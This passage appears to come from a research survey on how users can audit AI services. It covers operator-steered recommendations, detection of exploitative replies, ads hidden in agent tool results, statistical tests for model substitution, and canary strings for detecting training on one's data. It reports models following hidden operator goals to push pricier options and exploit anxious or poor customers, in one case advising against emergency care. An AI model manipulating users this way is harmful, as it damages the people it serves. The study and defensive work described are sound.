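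Each model played the assistant on a travel website that had sponsorship agreements with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700 with a comparable schedule. In 100 trials per model, the share of recommendations for the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

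Maier and colleagues then added one of four short requests to the user's message:

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
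| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's role. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction produced most of the effect even without a table. The instruction is still useful for anyone who mainly cares about price. It would help less with choosing a doctor, because few people could state the right criterion in a sentence. It also works only if the operator gives the model the cheaper options to list.

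Every trial included the sponsorship instruction, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have recommended the expensive flight without it. With a 1% commission, gpt-3.5-turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by no more than 7 percentage points.

The measured rates also depended on which model judged the answers. Scoring the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models with three different judges gave sponsored recommendation rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. The effect of the table request varied much less between judges, with rates from 1.0% to 1.9%. In an early run, one judge had too little room to finish its reasoning, which produced a false rate of 4.7%. A user-held tool that relies on a language model to score answers could fail in the same way.

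Asking for a comparison is unlikely to help someone who does not suspect a problem. In a further test, the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that would also count a warning against payday loans as promotion. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that the rate of such errors was below 2%. Even if they found no errors, a sample of 30 is too small to rule out a rate of up to about 10%.

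### Assistants that exploit what customers reveal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison missing from the flight experiment. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 fields, such as health, insurance and travel, each with two options. Fifteen models first answered each question 20 times without a hidden goal. If a model clearly preferred one option, the researchers made the other option the operator's goal. A rise in recommendations for that option was then strong evidence that the operator's instruction had changed the advice.

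The customer's message also revealed that the customer was anxious, was short of money, knew little about the subject or had nobody to ask. A matched message stated the opposite, so "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now".

In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the assistant had no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

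Altogether the models wrote 619,600 replies. Two other models labelled each reply for whether it pushed the operator's option and whether it exploited the customer's situation. A reply counted as exploitative if it used that situation as a reason to accept the option, decide immediately or stop asking others. Sympathy alone did not count. When two human annotators agreed on a label, it matched the two labelling models' shared label 96% of the time.

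The table gives the share of replies that pushed the operator's option under each instruction:

| Instruction in the system prompt | Nine open-weight models | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-6.1-sol | Gemini-3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Get the customer to take the option, but hide this goal | 26.2% | 28.2% | 1.4% | 49.4% |
| Get the customer to take the option | 54.1% | 66.9% | 2.1% | 88.0% |
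| The same, described as approved company policy | 62.5% | 80.2% | 1.6% | 89.0% |
| The same, with points for success | 69.3% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 82.9% |

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. GPT-6.1-sol almost never did, so a capable model does not have to obey such instructions.

To find out whether the assistants targeted vulnerable customers in particular, Jiang and colleagues compared two increases:

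Targeting = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

V is the share of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, and C is the share for the matched controls. For example, if a goal raises V from 5% to 30% and C from 3% to 18%, the targeting effect is 25 minus 15, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the rise in C removes any pressure that the assistant puts on everyone.

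In the open-weight models, the plain instruction produced a targeting effect of 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Customers with little knowledge were exploited slightly less than their controls, and having nobody to ask made no difference. Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who were anxious or short of money. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers short of money less than their controls, and advised one of them not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell.

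Some scenarios were dangerous. In one, the operator wanted a customer to sleep off a head injury at home, and Gemini-3.6-Flash used the customer's anxiety as a reason for them to rest in a dark room instead of going to the emergency department.

### What an outside auditor could detect

Jiang and colleagues gave their auditor only the customer's message and the assistant's reply, the same text a browser extension would have. They trained small language models to detect exploitation, using replies from the nine open-weight models under the plain instruction. They then tested these detectors on scenarios, instructions and models (GPT and Gemini) not used in training.

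The best detector distinguished exploitation from ordinary sales talk with about 85% accuracy on both the GPT and Gemini replies, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. A user who asks another chatbot whether a conversation is manipulative may therefore get a poor answer.

Accuracy on a balanced test overstates how well a detector would work in practice. In a more natural mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, one of the better detectors caught 67% of them, and 65% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its alarms would be correct. The best detector also missed more cases among the people who most needed it. In the GPT and Gemini replies, it missed 30% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who were short of money, but only 3% of those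 aimed at customers who said money was no problem.

It was much harder to show that an operator had ordered the push, since models sometimes push an option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a push from an assistant with a goal above a push from one without. For the GPT and Gemini models, this was 94% under the plain instruction but only 53% when the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal. Two people who tried the same task on 50 pushes from the hidden-goal condition were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detector on several kinds of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the 53% to 84%, but that helps only if real operators hide their goals in similar ways.

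Every conversation in the study was invented, written in English, and limited to a single exchange with two options. A real assistant could pressure users over several messages or mention only the options that suited the operator.

Customers can run only part of this experiment on a real assistant because they can't remove the operator's system prompt, but they can send the two matched messages many times and compare the replies. If the assistant exploited the user in 20% of one kind of conversation and 30% of the other, a tester would need about 290 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference as large as the one between rich and poor travellers in the flight experiment would be detectable with about ten of each.

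### Persuasion without an instruction

A chatbot can use persuasive techniques even when nobody has asked it to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The topics came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in half of the conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest.

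Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five models under test, searched the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that had not been told to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. Logical appeal was the most common, in 68.9% of the models' replies, followed by framing, in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health.

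These figures are a poor measure of manipulation because the list of techniques includes giving reasons and evidence, so a chatbot that explained its advice well would score highly. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone. A user-held detector based on this list would flag almost every answer.

The change under instructions to persuade is more useful to a tester. Framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and encouragement to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. A tester couldn't see these shifts in one conversation, but could look for similar ones by comparing hundreds of answers from each of two periods. They would still need to rule out an ordinary model update as the cause.

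### Advertisements that only the agent reads

Agents often get information from outside tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to send a request to another program and receive the result. Whoever runs a tool server can put ads in the result. The agent's model then selects what to pass on, so the user may receive a recommendation without seeing the ad or its label.

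In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. When they sent requests to the servers' tools, 226 servers returned ads. They could not include another 159,724 servers that required credentials, so the total number with ads is probably higher. Much of what they counted as advertising was affiliate links, which earn the server's owner a commission on purchases. The linked products might have appeared in the results anyway.

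Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. In a controlled comparison on 171 tools, repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent, for example from asking about a product to trying to buy it, reduced it by 0.40. The servers adapted their ads to the user's request but did not adapt the labels.

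A user may be able to see these ads if the agent runs on their own device, because its log of tool calls can contain the full result. They could then compare the result with the agent's answer and look for links with affiliate codes. Ordinary ad-blocking lists help very little. EasyList matched only 4.5% of the ad links, because many pointed to the tool server's own address or directly to a shop. Blocking those addresses would also block useful results.

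Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field for marking each ad in a tool's result. The program on the user's device could then show the label regardless of what the model wrote. This would work only if the server's owner filled in the field honestly. In earlier experiments, agents were less likely to choose items labelled as sponsored, so owners have a financial reason to leave the label out.

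### Test accounts run by AI models

Some personalisation develops over days or weeks, as a service learns from what a person reads and likes. Testing it requires accounts that behave like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues used GPT-4o to run such accounts on the social network X in November 2024.

The researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political attitudes, and planned 80 accounts for each. GPT-4o read every post with the persona's description and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each persona, they changed the age, gender or location that X could see on randomly chosen accounts. They did not change the description GPT-4o received, so the accounts kept the same rules of behaviour.

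X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts 39% more toxic content and 23% more right-leaning content than the feed of accounts they followed. The wider range of authors in the algorithmic feed may explain part of this difference. The results for age, gender and location were less clear. Across all personas, two of 18 effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but neither remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

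Morosini and colleagues then examined each persona separately, which gave 252 effects. Of these, 26 passed the threshold, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance. Further tests of all the effects together supported the conclusion that X responded to these attributes differently for different personas. But perhaps half of the 26 results were false alarms, so they could not show which personas were affected.

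An individual could not realistically run a study on this scale. Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 294 failed at verification. The other 826 supplied 9,733 days of data, or as much as 13,000 hours of browsing at eight sessions of about ten minutes a day. The researchers paid for internet connections that appeared to come from homes in the right states, and for a GPT-4o decision on each post. They also had grants and legal advice.

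Smaller studies face similar costs. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 100 paid residential connections. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, needed people to monitor the accounts continuously and powerful computers to analyse videos. This limited it to four topics, one location and ten days of main data collection. In all of these studies, the platform could also ban the accounts or treat them differently if it recognised them as test accounts.

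Asking a chatbot matched questions costs much less because it doesn't require weeks of simulated behaviour. One person could test for a large difference in an afternoon, and a consumer group could divide several hundred questions among its volunteers. Tests of how a chatbot's memory changes its advice over months would be closer in cost to the study of X.

### From a different answer to a changed decision

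Three claims about a steered answer are easily confused: that it differs from person to person, that the difference benefits the operator, and that it changes what people do. A user-held comparison can establish that an answer depends on a particular attribute if the tester assigns the attribute at random, repeats the test often enough and corrects for the number of comparisons. The result applies to the accounts and dates tested. A null result may mean only that the sample was too small.

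To show that the difference benefits the operator, a user needs evidence about money. A model may recommend a more expensive flight to a wealthy traveller because the flight is sponsored or because it predicts that the traveller would prefer it. An operator can also profit without changing the answer, for example by adding an affiliate code to a link it would have shown anyway. A user can sometimes find such a code or notice that the recommended option costs more, but usually only the operator's own records reveal secret payments and hidden instructions.

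Testing whether steering changes people's decisions requires experiments with people. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o acted as an adviser with a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. If 20% would otherwise have chosen it, that increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of 10,101 participants by Akbulut and colleagues (2026), which found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to estimate harm. Users' impressions are also unreliable, since participants in Sabour and colleagues' study still rated the advisers with hidden objectives as helpful.

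## Statistical tests of which model is answering

A controlled comparison assumes that the same model answers throughout. If the operator switches models between two rounds of questions, the answers can change for reasons unrelated to the attribute being tested. Many users also pay for a particular model and want to know that they are getting it. Model substitution means answering with a model other than the one advertised, or with an altered version of it. Statistical tests can sometimes detect this from the answers alone.

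### The problem in formal terms

A language model writes an answer by drawing one token, a word or part of a word, after another from a list of probabilities. For any prompt x, it therefore gives some probability to every possible answer y. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write these probabilities as P_spec(y | x) for the advertised model and P_actual(y | x) for whatever the operator runs. The user has to decide between two hypotheses:

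Honest service: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

Substitution: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompts x

The user sees only sampled answers, so most tests need many answers from the service, plus reference answers known to have come from the advertised model.

When operators substitute another model, it is usually to save money. A smaller model needs less hardware, and so does a compressed version of the same model. The main form of compression, quantisation, stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 70 gigabytes at eight. An operator may also divert requests because the advertised model is overloaded, which is more excusable but still gives users a model they did not choose.

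### Names, style and benchmark scores

Anyone with a chat window can ask a model its name, but the answer is nearly useless for identifying the model. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute in the study identified itself as the advertised model. Even without such a prompt, models can seldom identify more than their family. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded.

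Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers trained on labelled samples distinguished the writing of unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. But when they used such classifiers to tell four models from compressed versions of the same models, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

A user can also give the service a benchmark, a standard set of exam questions, and compare its score with the published one. This would expose a much weaker model but could miss a compressed version of the same model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its eight-bit version 77.8%. The questions are also public, so an operator can recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

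### Comparing samples with a reference

For an open-weight model, the user can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Checking for identical text does not work, because differences in hardware or software can change a word, after which the rest of the answer diverges. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling for two models and sent 100 prompts to several hosts, no host's outputs all matched those of their own copy.

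Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers instead. In their main experiment, the service and the reference each supplied about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It then combines the average similarities:

D = within the service's answers + within the reference answers − 2 × between the two sets

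If both sets came from the same model, D should be close to zero. To estimate how large D could get by chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating D each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a D at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a substitution when one has occurred. In simulations with compressed and otherwise altered models, this test had a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular host. It flagged 11 of them, while fewer than one would be expected by chance alone. Most audits cost well under a dollar.

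The test does not show why an endpoint differs. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a different model. Its answers were also less varied than the original's, which a change in the sampling settings could cause.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These carry far more information than the text, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. The user again needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison and must allow for small differences between machines. The operator can also stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

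### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

An operator can save money with less risk by substituting only some of the time. If 10% of requests go to a cheaper model at random, 20 prompts miss it entirely with this probability:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

With 44 prompts, the probability falls to about 1%. But these figures describe only the chance of receiving a substituted answer. The user still has to recognise it, and a cheaper model will answer many prompts just as the advertised one would.

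Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call a response that looks untypical of the advertised model a tell. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute and a fraction q of its answers are tells, the probability of finding none of them in n prompts is:

(1 − εq)^n

When ε is 10% and q is one half, a test with 20 prompts misses the substitution 36% of the time, and lowering that rate to 1% takes 90 prompts.

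The genuine model sometimes produces tells too. If 5% of its answers look untypical, a user who sends 90 prompts and raises an alarm at the first tell would accuse 99% of honest operators. The user instead has to count tells and check whether there are more than the genuine model would be expected to produce. With 10% substitution, the expected rate of tells rises only from 5% to 9.5%, and the user needs about 180 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 5% substitution, the user needs about 660. Halving the substitution rate therefore nearly quadruples the number of prompts needed, whereas the number would only double if the genuine model never produced tells.

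Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried to approximate that easier case with IRIS, a test that asks for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In Tian's experiments, for example, Google's Gemma chose 3 as its "random" digit 94% of the time in new conversations. IRIS compares the service's strings with those the advertised model tends to produce.

To test IRIS, researchers collected real answers from 17 models and mixed them to imitate a dishonest gateway. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute model, IRIS detected it with 80 queries 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. That average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were hard to separate, often because the models were closely related, and a careful operator would choose a closely related substitute.

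### API-TAIL and the problem of honest settings

Hosts can honestly run the same model in different ways. They choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and may add repetition penalties or their own system prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart, which they attributed to differences in compression and software.

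A test calibrated on one configuration may therefore flag an honest host. The tester can raise the threshold until every reasonable configuration passes, but the test may then detect nothing. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and a related test that ranks each answer among reference answers. With 200 requests, neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions in the paper's main comparison.

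API-TAIL relies on a difference between the two kinds of change. A setting such as temperature shifts all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The user needs the model's weights, and the test has three steps:

1. The user's copy of the model reads each answer from the service and calculates the surprisal of every token, the negative logarithm of its probability. A program subtracts the surprisal expected at each point, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation: z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance).
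2. The program finds the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
3. It counts the answers with a z score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

If the scores were exactly normally distributed, an honest answer's score would exceed 3 about once in 740 times. Real scores are not, so Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and set the threshold using the least favourable one. The resulting limits for 200 answers were between five and eight.

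They collected 143,955 responses from hosts of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from possible substitutes. On the 26 endpoints that they classed as plain and honest, the highest false positive rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, API-TAIL had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B with the host's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens:

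| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

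The last two rows are for the same model, so how a host runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks. Sending more requests did not help detect the developer's version. With 400 requests and 25% substitution, API-TAIL still detected it only 7% of the time.

These were constructed mixtures of real and locally generated answers, and Mei and colleagues did not catch any operator substituting a model. They also could not confirm that the 26 endpoints served the advertised models. They relied on the hosts' documentation and a short probe, and set aside ten endpoints that used heavy compression, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One host that openly added a system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A user would have to rule out explanations such as an added system prompt before accusing a host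 of substitution.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. A technically skilled user could rent one, but few people could run the test on a laptop.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5, but a user who buys access from a reseller can compare the reseller's responses with those of the official API. People turn to unofficial resellers when the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers (24 endpoints).

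The main test was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints, or 46%, matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers differed unusually from those of the official version.

Only some of the 11 mismatches suggest cheating. Six endpoints matched a cheaper or less capable model than the one advertised. For example, GPT-5 matched the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B at two resellers, and GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B at another. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution unlikely to save money. The remaining endpoint advertised DeepSeek-Chat and matched a dated version of DeepSeek's V3 model.

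The GPT-5 result is also less certain than it looks. At the two resellers where LLMmap identified the model sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, that model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse. LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have used different models for different requests.

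In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches would be expected to be a false alarm. However, the trial had only three honest endpoints, which did not reproduce any prompts and settings the resellers added. The audit gives good reason to distrust these services as a group, but weaker evidence about any one endpoint.

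A match does not guarantee the same quality either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

### Switching models during a conversation

Tian studied a reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four turns of a conversation and then switches to a cheaper one. The user's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so later turns cost more. In eight-turn conversations, the last four turns contained 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52–61%.

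The switch is also hard to detect, because the substitute imitates the style of the answers already in the conversation. A classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the replacement was Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model. Questions about random numbers still detected the substitutes, but a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. With a threshold based on new conversations, this test wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

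In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the user sends the conversation so far to the official API four times at each tested turn, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of the advertised model. If the reseller is serving that model, its reply has a 1 in 5 chance of ranking last on any one turn and a 1 in 625 chance of ranking last on four turns in a row.

In tests on two closed models, LINEUP detected 81% of substituted conversations after four turns, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The 16 replies from the official API cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. But many people buy from resellers because they cannot use the official API, so someone with access would have to run the test for them.

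### Verification from reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show a short summary beside the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose hiding a signature in that summary. Before the service launches, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary's tokens for each model. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use its chosen tokens more often. To check a response later, the auditor needs only the advertised model's name, the summary and the key. A program counts the chosen tokens and compares the total with what the advertised model normally produces.

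In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method, called SUMMARK, detected on average at least 97.5% of substitutions in each of three subject areas, with a false positive rate of 1%. Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly affected detection, but translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection on mathematics problems to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the signature passed 63% of the time.

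SUMMARK is only partly a user-held tool, because the operator has to install the add-on and the user has to trust the auditor who keeps the key. It also verifies only the summary, so an operator could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

### Closed models from their own operator

The reference available to the user determines what a difference can prove:

| Service under test | Reference | What a difference shows |
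|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from any host | The user's own copy | The host's version departs from the published model |
| Closed model from a reseller | The official API | The reseller's version departs from the official one |
| Closed model from its own operator | Earlier answers from the same service | Something has changed |

When a closed model is served by its own operator, users can at least watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter, "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages from two periods, then shuffles the measurements between periods to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. In trials on open-weight models, it could detect a single step of additional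 training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At the host Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. Their method looks for prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely reply. At a low temperature, even a slight change to the model can alter which of these tokens it returns, so the user only has to record the token. The method performed about as well as the best methods based on log probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

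Neither method identifies the cause of a change. A new model, heavier compression, a software update or a new system prompt can all alter the output. In 2025, for example, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X in three incidents. The Claude Code logs also did not establish the cause. A user would need evidence from the operator's hardware to establish which model is running.

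Change detection also depends on when the user starts collecting answers. If an operator has served a cheaper model since the first day, the earlier answers came from that model too, and the comparison will show no change.

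## Planted text that shows whether a model was trained on someone's data

A user who knows which model is answering still may not know what data it was trained on. A proxy on the user's device can record a conversation sent to the operator, but not whether the operator later trains on it. An outsider can only examine the finished model for signs of the text it learned from.

### Why a low score proves little

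Training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probabilities to the text in its training data. The model's loss on a text (the average surprisal per token) is therefore usually lower if the text was in that data. Membership inference uses such differences to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using only the models' predictions.

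A model can also have a low loss on a text it never trained on, because some texts are easy to predict. To rule this out, the user would need to know what the model's loss would have been without the text in its training data. Researchers can measure this for a small model by retraining it without the text, but outsiders lack the training data and the money to retrain a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the false positive rate is therefore unknown, and that an ordinary membership test cannot prove that such a model was trained on a particular text.

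They also reject the usual ways of estimating the false positive rate. One is to use articles published after the model's training data ends, but newer articles mention newer events, which can raise the loss by themselves. Another is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This avoids that problem, but a model may assign the published version a higher probability because it was trained on other texts that discuss it. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because so many articles discuss him.

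### A random string with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a canary, a unique item whose later treatment reveals what happened to the data around it. The test has three steps:

1. The user generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and format.
2. The user picks one at random, plants it in the text under test and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a new model comes out, the user obtains its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

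If the model did not train on the planted string, the user's random choice had no connection with the model, and the string is equally likely to have any rank. The probability that it comes among the k lowest of N candidates is at most:

k / N

The p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001, if the planted string ranks first among 1,000, and 0.01 if it ranks tenth. Some strings may rank higher for unrelated reasons, but this does not affect the calculation, because the user had only one chance in 1,000 of picking the string that would have ranked first anyway.

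The calculation assumes that the choice was random and that the string did not influence any other training text. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code meets the second condition better than a memorable sentence, which people might quote. The user also has to prove to others that they did not choose the string after seeing the scores, which they can do by publishing, in advance, a hash of a file that records the candidates and the choice. A user who tested 100 models that were not trained on their data would still have about a 10% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.001.

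A positive result shows that the string reached the training data, but not how it got there. Someone who wants to test both a chatbot and a web crawler therefore needs a different string for each.

### How many copies it takes

The ranking test limits false alarms but can easily miss that a model was trained on the data, because the model may learn almost nothing from a string that appears only once.

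Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, estimated how many times a string must appear in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, to be detectable. Most of that data is public, and the part from the question-and-answer network StackExchange contains many hashes, which look like random strings. The researchers could detect hashes reliably once the hashes occurred about 90 times. Length also affected detection. One 128-character hash stood out strongly after only 12 occurrences, whereas 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Repeating a hash within a single document seemed to help less than spreading it over many.

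In Wei and colleagues' smaller experiments, adding training data weakened the signal and enlarging the model strengthened it. BLOOM was trained on about 341 billion tokens, and some later models on more than ten trillion, so the figure of 90 is only a rough guide for current models.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted made-up sequences, called copyright traps, into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. Even with long traps and many repetitions, the test for whether a trap was in the training data reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would correctly rank a trap from the training data against one from outside it 75% of the time. That is clearly better than guessing but is weak evidence about any single trap.

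### Deduplication and deliberate filtering

Operators commonly remove repeated text before training, which can undermine a method that depends on repeating the planted text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of planted text against standard filters. A filter for long passages shared between documents removed about half the copies of a 100-token English passage but missed random ten-character strings because they were too short. A second filter, for nearly identical documents, missed both the passage and the strings.

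Cui and colleagues then built a filter to find planted text. It measured how often each phrase appeared and how surprising a language model found it, and both the random strings and the repeated passage stood out. Ordinary deduplication may therefore leave a canary in place, but an operator who wants to remove it has a good chance of doing so. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes traps whose copies differ slightly so that deduplication does not catch them, but says that an informed and motivated opponent could still remove them.

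Made-up facts are harder to filter out. Cui and colleagues invented a dessert called Heritage Pie and drew its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists. It came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many documents that repeated these facts in different words. The documents passed all three filters.

To see whether the fact survived training, the researchers further trained OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. They then trained it to answer questions. When asked about the pie, it gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But the documents made up roughly half a percent of the added text, a far larger share than one person's writing would have in a commercial model's training data.

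### When the service returns only text

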